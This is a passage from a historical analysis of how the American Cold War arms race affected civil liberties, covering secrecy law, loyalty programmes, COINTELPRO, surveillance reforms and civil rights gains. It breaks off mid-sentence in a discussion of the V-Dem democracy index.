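In March 1979, eight years after failing to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, the government won a court order barring *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had used public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. Judge Robert Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorised injunctions and the article was technical rather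 than historical. He feared that wrongly allowing publication might help another country build a hydrogen bomb and contribute to nuclear war.

The order lasted about six months. During that time a researcher found a report with similar information on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where the government designed nuclear weapons. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No higher court ruled on whether the government can forbid a citizen to publish restricted data that he has worked out for himself, so the government still has that power. Because the United States was not at war and the rule concerned warhead design, this is one of the clearest cases of the arms race itself restricting speech, though such cases were rare.

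The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. It exempts classified documents, and in 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not question an official's decision to classify one. Congress changed the law the next year, in the middle of the arms race and over President Ford's veto, so that judges could examine such documents in private and decide whether they were properly classified. In *Reynolds*, the Court had discouraged judges from using that power. In practice, judges have usually deferred to the agencies. The Moynihan Commission found that requesters routinely waited up to several years and often received pages full of deletions.

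The table shows how long some important secrets lasted.

| Secret | Began | Became public | Years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers | 1969 | 1971 | 2 | Leak |
| NSC-68 | 1950 | 1975 | 25 | Official release |
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1976, in outline | 31 | Press reports |
| Hanford iodine release | 1949 | 1986 | 37 | Local demands for records |
| Commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons | 1957 | 1998 | 41 | Researchers' requests |
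| B-29 accident report | 1948 | 1996 | 48 | Declassification |

In five of the six cases, the public learned of the decisions at least 25 years later, when most of the officials responsible had retired or died. An official in the 1950s had little reason to fear oversight that came so late. The Freedom of Information Act and the Pentagon Papers ruling made a real difference after 1970, and few governments in long arms races have allowed their citizens as much. But they did much more to restore the public's ability to learn about past decisions than its ability to influence current ones. Quick corrections usually required someone to break the law and risk prison.

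## Loyalty tests, prosecutions and domestic surveillance

The largest losses of liberty in the United States during the Cold War came from loyalty tests, prosecutions and domestic surveillance. The government had to decide whom to trust with its secrets, but it tested the loyalty of millions of people, most of whom had no secrets to give away. Thousands lost their jobs because of their opinions, associations or private lives, and courts convicted about a hundred Communists of offences that amounted to teaching or advocating revolution. Federal agencies also read private letters and telegrams for decades and secretly tried to break up lawful political groups.

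### Truman's loyalty programme

President Truman's *Executive Order 9835* (1947) required a loyalty check on every civilian employee of the executive branch and every applicant for such a job. Its preamble states that the loyalty of the great majority of employees was beyond question, but that even one disloyal employee was a threat to democracy.

Officials first looked up each name in the files of the FBI and other agencies. If they found anything suspicious, FBI agents questioned the person's neighbours and colleagues, and a loyalty board then considered the case. Employees could bring a lawyer and witnesses, but they often could not find out who had accused them. The attorney general gave the boards a list of organisations that he considered totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. In his *Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*, Truman insisted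 that membership of a listed group would not mean automatic dismissal.

The loyalty test became easier to fail. In 1947 a board needed reasonable grounds to believe an employee was disloyal. From April 1951 it needed only a reasonable doubt about the employee's loyalty, which in effect moved the burden of proof to the accused, according to *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*. In 1953 President Eisenhower made security the main test instead of loyalty, so officials could dismiss loyal people who drank too much or whose private lives might expose them to blackmail. Agencies dismissed thousands of gay, lesbian and bisexual employees as security risks in the 1950s and 1960s, according to OutHistory's *U.S. President Truman Creates Loyalty-Security Program*.

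The programme found very little at first. By March 1948 the boards had reviewed more than 420,000 employees, picked out 399 for further investigation and found eight cases of disloyalty, according to a reference article from EBSCO. Published counts of later dismissals run from about 300 to 8,000, mostly because they cover different years and different grounds:

- Counts limited to Truman's presidency and to loyalty cases give roughly 300 to 500 dismissals. The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956) gives a similar figure, 414 employees suspended as risks between 1947 and 1952.
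- The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes an estimate for 1947 to 1956, which includes Eisenhower's first years. In that time the government screened more than five million workers, dismissed about 2,700, and saw another 12,000 resign.
- The Civil Service Commission reported that 8,008 "security risks" had left federal employment, but 5,912 of those cases had nothing to do with loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*. Eisenhower's officials had a reason to prefer the larger total, because it suggested that the Democrats had left the government full of dangerous people.

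The middle estimate is the most useful measure of the harm, though the resignations are hard to interpret because some people left to avoid a hearing and others would have changed jobs anyway. Even counting every resignation, about three in every thousand screened workers lost or gave up their jobs.

A hearing could be humiliating even for employees who kept their jobs. Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse*, which describes a collection of case studies by the lawyer Adam Yarmolinsky, reports that one board asked a black employee whether a suspected Communist's skin was darker than hers, and by how much. She eventually went back to work.

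Loyalty and security tests reached well beyond the federal civil service. *Loyalty-Security Programs*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the armed services, employees of defence and atomic contractors, merchant seamen, and workers in a few states with programmes of their own. Ralph Brown, a law professor at Yale, estimated in a 1958 book that about 13.5 million people, roughly one American worker in five, had jobs that required some kind of test. Many of them only had to sign an oath or fill in a form, and Brown put the number who lost their jobs at a little over 10,000.

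The Supreme Court eventually narrowed these programmes. In 1956 it ruled for Kendrick Cole, a food and drug inspector, and limited summary dismissals on security grounds to sensitive jobs. William Greene, an engineer, had lost his clearance and his job with a defence contractor because of accusations by people he could not question. The Court ruled for him in 1959, after he had been out of the industry for six years.

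### Dennis and Yates

The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to organise a group that did. In July 1948 the Truman administration charged the leaders of the American Communist Party under this law. It accused them of conspiring to organise a party that would teach and advocate revolution, but not of spying or planning any particular act of violence. A New York jury convicted 11 of them in October 1949, three weeks after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, and the judge sentenced all 11 to prison.

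The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). In earlier cases, it had said that the government could punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, reinterpreted that standard using a formula from Learned Hand, an appeals judge in the case. Under the formula, a court asks whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justifies the restriction on speech. If the evil is grave enough, even a small chance of it can justify prison. This test is dangerous in an arms race because more destructive weapons make the feared disaster worse, so the test protects less speech.

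By 1957 the government had charged more than 140 people under the act and won around 100 convictions, some of which higher courts later overturned. Congress also passed the Communist Control Act of 1954, which stripped the Communist Party of its legal rights, though officials hardly used it.

In June 1957, the Supreme Court's decision in *Yates v. United States* made further prosecutions very difficult. The Court held that the Smith Act covered urging people to act, now or in the future, but not teaching revolution as an abstract doctrine. It cleared five of the 14 defendants and allowed new trials for the other nine, but prosecutors dropped those cases for lack of evidence. Junius Scales, a party official, went to prison in 1961 in a case that had begun before *Yates*, and President Kennedy freed him the next year. The government prosecuted nobody after 1957 under the laws against planning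 or advocating its overthrow, according to *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of the Church Committee's Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies.

*Yates* came four months before Sputnik, and the alarm over the satellite did not revive the prosecutions. They ended while the Soviet threat was growing, which counts against the fourth link in the chain.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

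J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead with it. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. The following April, a three-member board began a hearing on whether to restore it.

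The charges against J. Robert Oppenheimer combined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb with his links to Communists in the 1930s and early 1940s, most of which officials had known about when they cleared him to build the atomic bomb. FBI agents listened to his conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's lawyer questioned him using secret documents that his own lawyers could not read.

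The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because he had shown too little enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the decision four to one in June 1954, a day before his contract as an adviser expired. They cited his character and associations and said they were not punishing him for his advice. Those grounds are hard to separate from his advice, since he would probably not have faced a hearing if he had supported the bomb.

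In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the secretary of energy, annulled the decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, because the commission had broken its own rules. He never went to prison, and he kept his academic post in Princeton, so he lost less than many clerks and teachers did. But the government had shown other scientists that advising against a weapon could end their careers as advisers, and it needed such advice to run the arms race sensibly.

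### Who was afraid to speak

In the summer of 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer had two polling organisations interview about 4,900 people across the country and 1,500 local leaders, such as mayors and newspaper publishers. Sixty-eight per cent of the public would not have let a Communist give a speech, according to Good Authority's *Is Joe McCarthy Still with Us?*. About half of the local leaders would have allowed it.

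*Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties* (Stouffer, 1955) found that only about 13 per cent of the public said they felt less free to speak their minds than they used to. When asked what they worried about, fewer than 1 per cent mentioned either Communists at home or civil liberties. Most Americans seem to have had no unpopular opinions they wanted to express, so these low figures are compatible with severe fear among the minority who did. Stouffer also found that people who saw a high risk to the nation were markedly less tolerant. This fits Crawford's argument that fear reduces tolerance, although intolerant people may also be quicker to see danger.

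In the spring of 1955, Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens surveyed 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges for *The Academic Mind* (1958). Nearly half showed apprehension about attacks on their opinions or teaching. More respondents admitted to worrying than to changing what they taught or wrote. Teachers with liberal views worried most, and they were also more likely to be accused, so much of the fear was realistic.

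Later surveys make it harder to blame this feeling on the arms race. *Intolerance and political repression in the United States* (Gibson 2008) compared Stouffer's results with a 2005 survey. Intolerance had declined somewhat, though 54 per cent would still refuse to let a Communist speak. But more people felt constraints on their own freedom than in 1954, although the Soviet Union had been gone for 14 years. The question about speaking one's mind asks people to compare the present with their own past, so it is a poor measure of how much freedom they had at either date.

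### COINTELPRO

When courts made it harder to prosecute Communists, the FBI turned to secret methods. In August 1956 it began the first of five programmes called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", to disrupt political groups and discredit their members. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) reports that FBI witnesses traced the first programme to Supreme Court rulings that had made the Smith Act unenforceable. The witnesses seem to have misremembered the order of events, since the Court did not limit the Act in *Yates* until ten months later, but it had already ruled against the government in other communist cases that spring. The courts' protection of Communists therefore looks less complete than it did in 1957.

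FBI headquarters approved 2,370 COINTELPRO actions, more than half of them against the Communist Party. Some were silly, such as mailing Reader's Digest articles to college administrators. In others, agents sent anonymous letters accusing people of adultery, persuaded employers to fire them, or falsely identified members of violent groups as police informers. The FBI reported at least four assaults as results of its actions.

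The FBI's targets spread well beyond people with links to Moscow. In 1960 agents began looking for Communists inside other organisations, including a local scout troop. In 1961 they added the Socialist Workers Party, a small Trotskyist group hostile to the Communist Party. The FBI had no evidence that the party had engaged in espionage, and one of its stated reasons for targeting the party was that it openly ran candidates for office. The FBI started programmes against the Ku Klux Klan in 1964, black organisations in 1967 and the student left in 1968. It also tried for years to destroy Martin Luther King, and once sent him a recording from hidden microphones with a note that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

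The FBI ended the programmes in April 1971, a few weeks after activists burgled one of its offices in Media, Pennsylvania, and gave the files to newspapers. Of more than 1,000 documents, only two concerned white nationalist groups and most concerned nonviolent groups on the left, according to HeinOnline (2026). The files came from one small office near several colleges, so the Church Committee's national figures are a better guide to the programmes as a whole.

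### Opened mail and copied telegrams

The table gives the Church Committee's main counts of surveillance, which overlap because several agencies often watched the same people.

| Activity | Years | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| FBI domestic intelligence files | To 1975 | More than 500,000 at headquarters |
| FBI list of people to detain in an emergency | 1950s | At least 26,000 people |
| FBI mail opening | 1940–66 | At least 130,000 letters |
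| CIA mail opening | 1953–73 | Nearly 250,000 letters, 1.5 million names indexed |
| SHAMROCK | 1945–75 | Millions of telegrams |
| Army files on civilians | Mid-1960s–1971 | About 100,000 people |
| CIA's Operation CHAOS | 1967–73 | 300,000 names indexed, files on 7,200 Americans |

SHAMROCK was the largest programme for intercepting Americans' messages. The army started it in August 1945, and the National Security Agency (NSA) took it over in 1952. Three telegraph companies handed over copies of international telegrams, although their lawyers had warned this would be illegal in peacetime. In 1947 James Forrestal, the defence secretary, told the companies that the programme served the national interest and that Truman approved. They asked for the same assurance in 1949, but the Church Committee (1975) found no evidence that they asked again.

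SHAMROCK was first meant to obtain the coded telegrams of foreign governments, which is ordinary intelligence work. But the NSA also had access to nearly all the private telegrams carried by two of the companies. In later years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976). From 1967 the analysts searched the NSA's intercepts for the names of antiwar and civil rights activists, to see whether foreign governments were supporting the activists. The analysts found no significant foreign support.

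The CIA's mail opening also began with letters to and from the Soviet Union. It produced some useful information, and officials considered seven of the 12 CIA and FBI mail programmes successful, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports*. All 12 were illegal. The agencies knew that opening mail was against the law but worried mainly about getting caught. The mail they opened included a letter to Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president.

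Presidents of both parties used intelligence agencies against political opponents. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI to check the names of his Republican opponent's staff, and he received reports from its surveillance of the Democratic convention. Nixon received political information from wiretaps he had authorised. This gave presidents an unfair advantage in elections but did not keep them in power. Johnson's party lost the presidency in 1968, and Nixon had to resign.

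### The reforms of 1976 to 1978

The Church Committee blamed Congress and successive attorneys general as well as the agencies. Its inquiry followed press reports, the burglary in Pennsylvania and the Watergate scandal. Several reforms came soon after the inquiry. In February 1976 President Ford issued an order restricting the intelligence agencies, partly to forestall stricter rules from Congress, according to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*. His attorney general, Edward Levi, wrote guidelines that tied the FBI's domestic investigations more closely to crime and violence. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977.

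The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a special court for national security wiretaps inside the United States. To get a warrant, officials had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. They could not base that finding about an American solely on constitutionally protected speech. The court met in secret and approved almost every request in its first two decades, so the act's main effect may have been to deter officials from making requests they could not justify.

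These rules changed what the agencies did. The number of open domestic security investigations at the FBI fell from more than 21,000 in mid-1973 to about 600 in late 1976. But in the early 1980s the FBI spent years investigating an American group that opposed President Reagan's policy in El Salvador, and found no crime that would justify the investigation. Still, Congress and the executive cut back domestic surveillance 15 years before the arms race ended, and it did not return to anything near its old scale during Reagan's military build-up.

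### Spies, parties and the first Red Scare

The American government had good reason to fear Soviet espionage. In 1946 its codebreakers began to read wartime Soviet telegrams in a project called Venona, which the government made public in 1995. They read at least part of about 3,000 messages, which refer to several hundred people in the United States who had helped Soviet intelligence. The messages helped to identify Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg as spies. The government executed Rosenberg and his wife, Ethel, in 1953. The American Communist Party had supplied some of the spies, and the FBI had evidence of this long before Venona became public.

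Venona justifies looking for spies, but it is a much weaker justification for testing the opinions of millions. Most of the spying it revealed had taken place by 1945, and the leads came from codebreaking and defectors. The mass checks had at least one success. U.S. News & World Report's *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* credits Eisenhower's recheck of federal workers with exposing Joseph Petersen, an official sentenced to seven years in prison for misusing secret intelligence. However, he had been passing the intelligence to the Netherlands, an American ally.

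The United States had also had a Red Scare in 1919 and 1920, when it was disbanding its wartime army and had no arms race with Russia. The Bolsheviks had taken power in 1917, and the United States was experiencing huge strikes and a series of bombings. Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer had thousands of foreign radicals arrested for deportation, and the New York legislature expelled five elected Socialists. The panic faded during 1920, after Labor Department officials cancelled many of the deportation warrants and a communist uprising that Palmer had predicted did not happen. Fear of communism was therefore enough to start a Red Scare without an arms race. According to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia's *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare*, the second one lasted longer and was more pervasive. The arms race may therefore have helped to prolong it.

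Party competition helped to start and spread the second Red Scare. The Republicans had been out of the White House since 1933, and they won control of Congress in November 1946 after accusing the Democrats of being soft on communism. Later that month Truman set up the commission that designed his loyalty programme. According to EBSCO, his administration did not think communist subversion was a major problem but felt political pressure to respond. From February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy, a Republican from Wisconsin, accused one official after another of being a Communist, usually without good evidence. According to *Red Scare?* (2017), other politicians let him continue partly because they thought the public supported him. The Senate condemned him in December 1954, by which time his party held the White House and he had begun attacking the army.

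In *Political Intolerance and Political Repression During the McCarthy Red Scare*, the political scientist James Gibson (1988) compared public and elite opinion in different states with the anticommunist laws that many states passed in these years. He concluded that elites were generally responsible for the laws and that the mass public was not. This contradicts a common theory that ordinary people demand repression and more tolerant leaders restrain them. The leaders in Stouffer's study were more tolerant than the public on average, but the less tolerant ones still passed repressive laws.

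Every U.S. state faced the same Soviet weapons, so the arms race cannot explain why some states were more repressive than others. It could still have raised fear everywhere, which a comparison between states would miss. Gibson's conclusion may also be too simple for some places. *Red Scare Politics*, a study of California from 1940 to 1970, found pressure from both politicians and the public.

### The arms race's share

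The arms race is most clearly to blame for what happened to people who worked on weapons. Oppenheimer's hearing, held between the wars in Korea and Vietnam, was partly about his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The clearance rules under which Greene lost his job also existed to protect military technology. Some vetting was necessary, as the Fuchs case shows, but secret accusers and tests of opinion were not.

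Weapons had less to do with the loyalty tests for ordinary civil servants and the Smith Act trials. The House set up its committee on un-American activities in 1938, the Smith Act dates from 1940, and Truman issued his loyalty order when only the United States had atomic bombs. Jahoda and Cook noted in *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952) that people largely understood the Cold War as a conflict of ideas, which made a citizen's opinions seem relevant to national security. The Soviet bomb, the communist victory in China and the Korean War then made the danger look greater. These events all came within ten months of one another, so we cannot use their timing to separate their effects.

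COINTELPRO began in peacetime against the Communist Party, which had real ties to the Soviet Union, so much of the program's early activity can be blamed on the rivalry with Moscow. Its later growth, like most of the army's spying on civilians, was a response to riots, the civil rights movement and protests against the Vietnam War. The arms race contributed mainly by giving the agencies money, permission to work in secret, and the public's trust in their handling of Communists.

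The secrecy of domestic surveillance did more lasting damage to democratic checks than the loyalty tests did. A dismissed clerk or a convicted Communist could appeal, and by the late 1950s the courts had begun to rule in their favour. People whose letters the CIA opened could not sue because they did not know about it, and most members of Congress did not know enough to object. It took about 20 years to stop the CIA's mail opening and 30 to stop SHAMROCK, the secret collection of international telegrams.

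## Rights that grew during the Cold War

The FBI was still running COINTELPRO when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965. In Mississippi, where officials had used literacy tests and threats to keep Black citizens from voting, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent in 1964 to about 60 per cent in 1967. The Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools in 1954 and given poor defendants the right to a lawyer in 1963. In 1969 it held that a state could punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech was meant to cause immediate lawbreaking and was likely to do so. This protected far more speech than the Court's 1951 ruling in *Dennis*.

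These gains came during the arms race, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such races erode democracy. Scholars have suggested two ways the Cold War helped cause them. The government may have extended rights to improve its reputation abroad, or it may have needed soldiers and taxpayers badly enough to offer them something in return.

### Reputation abroad

The legal historian Mary Dudziak (1988), in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, argued that the US government turned against segregation partly because it was hurting American foreign policy. After the Second World War, newspapers around the world reported on the treatment of Black Americans and of dark-skinned diplomats visiting the United States, and Soviet propagandists used the subject constantly. The State Department was trying to win over governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America. In 1946 Dean Acheson, then acting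 secretary of state, wrote that it was often next to impossible to give foreign critics a satisfactory answer.

In December 1952 the Truman administration took this argument to the Supreme Court in a brief supporting the Black families in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. "Racial discrimination furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills," the administration wrote. The brief included a new letter from Acheson, by then secretary of state, who wrote that the damage to foreign relations had grown steadily for six years and that foreign critics had singled out segregated schools. It also quoted a presidential committee's finding that restaurants and hotels in Washington often refused to serve foreign officials they mistook for Black Americans, then served them once they proved to be foreigners.

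The foreign policy argument takes up about three of the brief's thirty-odd pages. The government wanted a ruling it could show to the world, but it was prepared to accept a narrow one. Lower courts had found the Black schools in Virginia, South Carolina and Delaware physically inferior, so the government suggested that the Supreme Court could rule for the families there without deciding whether "separate but equal" schools were lawful. It advised the Court to overrule the doctrine only if it had to decide that question, and then to leave room for an orderly transition.

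It is hard to know how much this influenced the justices, since their opinion in *Brown* does not mention foreign relations. Dudziak thinks they were receptive because they had been dealing with the Cold War in loyalty cases. The change of chief justice may have mattered more. Chief Justice Vinson, who seems to have been reluctant to overturn segregation, died in September 1953, between the first hearing and the decision. His successor, Earl Warren, worked hard for a unanimous ruling.

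The movement against segregation also had causes older than the Cold War. Lawyers for the NAACP, the main Black civil rights organisation, had been bringing cases against segregated education since the 1930s. Washington Monthly describes how Thurgood Marshall, its chief lawyer, argued against the Texas Democratic Party's whites-only primary during the Second World War. He won the case in 1944. Millions of Black southerners had moved to northern cities where they could vote, so presidential candidates had to compete for their votes. *The Strange Career of Racial Liberalism* also points to the crisis of the European empires, which the war had hastened, and to Black soldiers who had fought for freedom overseas and came home to segregation. In a footnote, Dudziak calls Cold War foreign policy "one critical factor, among others", and says that moral conviction and Black political pressure mattered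 too.

A government that mainly wants a better image may also settle for little real change. In *Brown as a Cold War Case* (2004), Dudziak observes that the change in the law helped the country's reputation whether or not any schools desegregated. Ten years after *Brown*, only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.

Little Rock, Arkansas, shows both the strength of the motive and its limits. In September 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort nine Black students into a high school there, and told the country on television that its enemies were gloating over the crisis. But *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* (Dudziak, 1997) describes the desegregation that the courts eventually upheld there as token, and concludes that formal equality was enough to meet the needs of the Cold War. Most of the real change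 in southern schools came after 1964, when Congress, following years of civil rights protests and mass arrests, let the government withhold money from segregated districts.

Reputation also mattered because of the ideological conflict, apart from the arms race. Acheson first complained in 1946, three years before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. The United States needed a good reputation in Africa because it was competing with Moscow for the allegiance of new countries, and it would have needed one even if neither side had built missiles. If the loyalty programme of 1947 came too early to count heavily against the arms race, the State Department's early interest in civil rights should not count heavily in its favour.

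### Whom the Cold War silenced

The same concern for reputation led the government to punish Black Americans who described their country's failings to foreigners. In 1951 William Patterson, leader of the left-wing Civil Rights Congress, took a petition to the United Nations in Paris. It accused the United States of genocide and documented 153 killings and 344 other violent crimes against Black people since 1945. The American embassy asked him to give up his passport. He refused, and officials seized it when he came home, saying that further travel would not be in the country's best interest.

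The government had kept a Black critic of the United States at home, but a few months later the State Department sponsored an African tour by Max Yergan, a Black activist who had broken with the communist movement. Dudziak found that the American consul in Lagos arranged press coverage for Yergan's speech, in which he said that Black Americans were gaining rights and had rejected communism. Two local newspapers were unimpressed.

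Patterson was close to the Communist Party, but the pressure also affected people who were not. In 1947 the NAACP sent the United Nations its own petition, written mainly by the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois. Eleanor Roosevelt, who sat on both the NAACP's board and the American delegation, refused to introduce the petition for fear of harming the country's reputation. In 1951 federal prosecutors charged Du Bois with failing to register his peace group as a foreign agent. A judge acquitted him, but the State Department still denied him a passport until 1958, when the Supreme Court ruled that the department could not refuse passports because of applicants' beliefs.

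Segregationists also used the Cold War, calling integration a communist plot. Southern legislatures set up committees to investigate the NAACP as subversive. The organisation had voted in 1950 to expel communists from its branches, but this did little to protect it. Alabama kept it from operating in the state from 1956 to 1964.

Anticommunism therefore both helped the movement and narrowed it. Activists who asked for rights the Constitution already promised could present themselves as patriots. Those who linked race to colonialism, poverty or the arms race ran a much greater risk. The FBI, for example, set out to destroy Martin Luther King. Nobody can say whether a movement with its left wing intact would have won more for poor people or frightened off the white moderates whose votes it needed in Congress.

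### Bargaining with soldiers and taxpayers

A state that needs a mass army and heavy taxes depends on the cooperation of ordinary people, who can strike, evade taxes or refuse to serve. It may have to offer them votes or benefits in return. On this view, mobilisation strengthens democracy, and the gains should be largest when the state needs the most people.

The clearest Cold War example came in 1948, when Congress was considering a new draft. A. Philip Randolph, the leader of the Black railway porters' union, told a Senate committee that he would urge young Black men to refuse to serve in a segregated army. Congress passed the draft in June without banning segregation, and in July President Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces. Randolph's threat was only part of the reason, because Truman also needed Black votes in the November election. The army resisted until the Korean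 War, when white units ran short of men and commanders filled the gaps with Black soldiers. The army had disbanded nearly all its segregated units by the end of 1954.

The political scientists Klinkner and Smith, in *The Unsteady March* (1999), turned this pattern into a general claim about American history. They argue that the country has made substantial progress towards racial equality only when three conditions held together:

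1. A large war had required the economic and military mobilisation of Black Americans.
2. The nature of the enemy had led American leaders to justify the war by appealing to equality and democracy.
3. A domestic protest movement was strong enough to make those leaders act on what they had said.

They find three such periods: the years after the Revolution, when northern states began to abolish slavery; Reconstruction after the Civil War; and 1941 to 1968, which spans the Second World War and the first half of the Cold War. They write that progress stopped or reversed for 60 to 75 years at a time between these periods.

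Klinkner and Smith drew the conditions from the same three periods that the conditions are supposed to explain, so the good fit proves little. They call their answer "only suggestive" and ask specialists to test it. The First World War is an obvious difficulty. The United States put more than 350,000 Black men in uniform and said that it was fighting for democracy, but the war made race relations worse, as an essay in The New York Review of Books points out. One could reply that the protest movement was still too weak or the war too short, but a theory with three conditions can often be defended by saying that one of them was missing.

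The arms race does not fit the first condition very well either. Congress passed its most important civil rights laws in 1964 and 1965, more than ten years after the Korean armistice, and most of the work on them came before large ground forces reached Vietnam. Klinkner and Smith allow for this by counting soldiers mobilised for "possible combat". But the country kept more than two million people in uniform until the end of the 1980s, and the period of progress they identify ends in 1968. The protest movement seems to explain the timing better than the size of the military.

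Taxes followed a similar pattern. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied income and inheritance taxes in twenty countries over two centuries. They found that governments raised taxes on the rich most steeply when they mobilised for the two world wars, and that countries which did not mobilise raised them much less. Giving poorer people the vote had no comparable effect. They argue that conscription made a new argument about fairness persuasive. If the state was taking young men's lives while others stayed home and profited from the war, it should also take more of the profits.

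That argument is much weaker for an arms race, in which most people contribute money but few have to risk their lives. The top rate of American income tax was still 91 per cent in 1963 but fell to 70 per cent by 1965. It then fell to 28 per cent between 1981 and 1988, a period that included Reagan's military build-up. By then the country was buying expensive weapons and paying volunteers to operate them.

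Soldiers' benefits also depended on fighting. Congress gave veterans of the Second World War and Korea money for college, but gave none to men who joined after January 1955, though the draft continued. In 1966, with troops in Vietnam, it created a new programme that also covered the men who had been left out since 1955.

The vote at eighteen is the period's best-known exchange of military service for rights. After Congress lowered the draft age to eighteen in 1942, supporters of a lower voting age began to argue that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Georgia lowered its voting age the next year. Eisenhower endorsed the change in 1954, but a constitutional amendment fell short of a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The idea then made little progress for more than a decade, while peacetime conscription continued.

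The Vietnam War revived the push to lower the voting age. In 1970 Congress lowered it to eighteen by ordinary law, but that December the Supreme Court held that Congress could do this only for federal elections. Most states faced the expense and confusion of keeping two sets of electoral rolls. Congress proposed the Twenty-sixth Amendment in March 1971, and the states ratified it in about a hundred days, faster than any other amendment. They moved quickly partly because of this administrative problem, but Congress had acted in the first place because of the war and the protests against it. About 11 million people gained the vote, including women, whom the government could not draft, and they kept it when the draft ended two years later.

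Most of these bargains followed a shooting war rather than the arms race. The volunteer force is a partial exception. Once the services could no longer draft men, they had to recruit more women. Women's share of active-duty personnel grew from about 2 per cent in the early 1970s to about 11 per cent in 1990, and Congress opened the military academies to women in 1975. But the state made this bargain because it needed their labour, and it would no longer have that reason if machines could do the work.

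### The Supreme Court in wartime

If the pressure of war generally leads to more rights, people who claim their rights were violated should do better in court during wars. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) tested this in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, using all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the Supreme Court decided with a full opinion in its 1941 to 2001 terms. They counted a case as wartime if the Court heard it during the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf War of 1991 or the invasion of Afghanistan. About 23 per cent of the cases were wartime cases.

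The Court happened to be more liberal during most of the wars, so simply comparing wartime and peacetime rulings would be misleading. The researchers instead matched each wartime case with similar peacetime cases, based on the justices' political leanings, the lower court's ruling, the year, and whether the case had received national attention. They used the remaining difference between the wartime and peacetime rulings to estimate the effect of war.

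In cases that had nothing to do with the war, the chance of a ruling for the person claiming a right fell by about 10 percentage points. Estimates ranged from 7 to 16 points depending on how cases were matched, and the effect varied by type of case. *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, the researchers' own summary, reports that claimants have won about 49 per cent of the time since 1953, so a drop of 10 points is large.

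| Type of case | Change in the chance of winning during a war |
|---|---|
| First Amendment (speech, press, religion) | Down 13 points |
| Civil rights, including race and sex discrimination | Down 10 points |
| Criminal procedure | Down 8 points |
| Due process | No clear change |
| Cases arising from the war itself | No clear change |

The last row surprised the researchers, since most scholars had assumed that judges defer to the government most in cases about the war. They suggest that in such cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress authorised what the president did, as they had in *Youngstown*. This explanation is plausible, but the finding is less certain than it looks, because only 62 cases arose from a war and reached the Court during it. With so few cases, the main estimates have a margin of error of more than 20 points in either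 direction, so the effect in these cases could easily be as large as in ordinary ones.

Epstein and colleagues say that the fall in civil rights cases casts doubt on the view, held by scholars including Klinkner and Dudziak, that international crises help minorities. The fall is evidence against the idea that judges become more generous during crises. But Klinkner and Smith focus mainly on what Congress and presidents do after a war, and Epstein and colleagues' civil rights category covers much more than race.

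The study is also only indirect evidence about arms races, because it does not treat the Cold War as a war. Its peacetime cases include those from 1953 to 1965 and from 1973 to 1990, so the comparison would miss any caution that the arms race produced in the justices throughout those years. The study measures the extra effect of fighting, which was consistent in the Second World War and small in Vietnam. It found that the Court returned to its usual pattern after each war.

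### What a rising democracy index can hide

The liberal democracy index from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, combines the gains and losses into a single score from 0 to 1. V-Dem asks experts on each country to rate its institutions for every year and combines their answers in a statistical model. The score for the United States was roughly 0.6 in the late 1940s and changed little until the early 1960s. It then climbed to a little over 0.8 by the late 1970s and stayed near that level until 1991. The exact figures shift slightly with each yearly edition of the index.

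So by this measure the United States was clearly more democratic at the end of the arms race than at the beginning. That is strong evidence against Lasswell's garrison state, in which elections become a show. It is much weaker evidence that the race did no harm, partly because of how V-Dem calculates the index:

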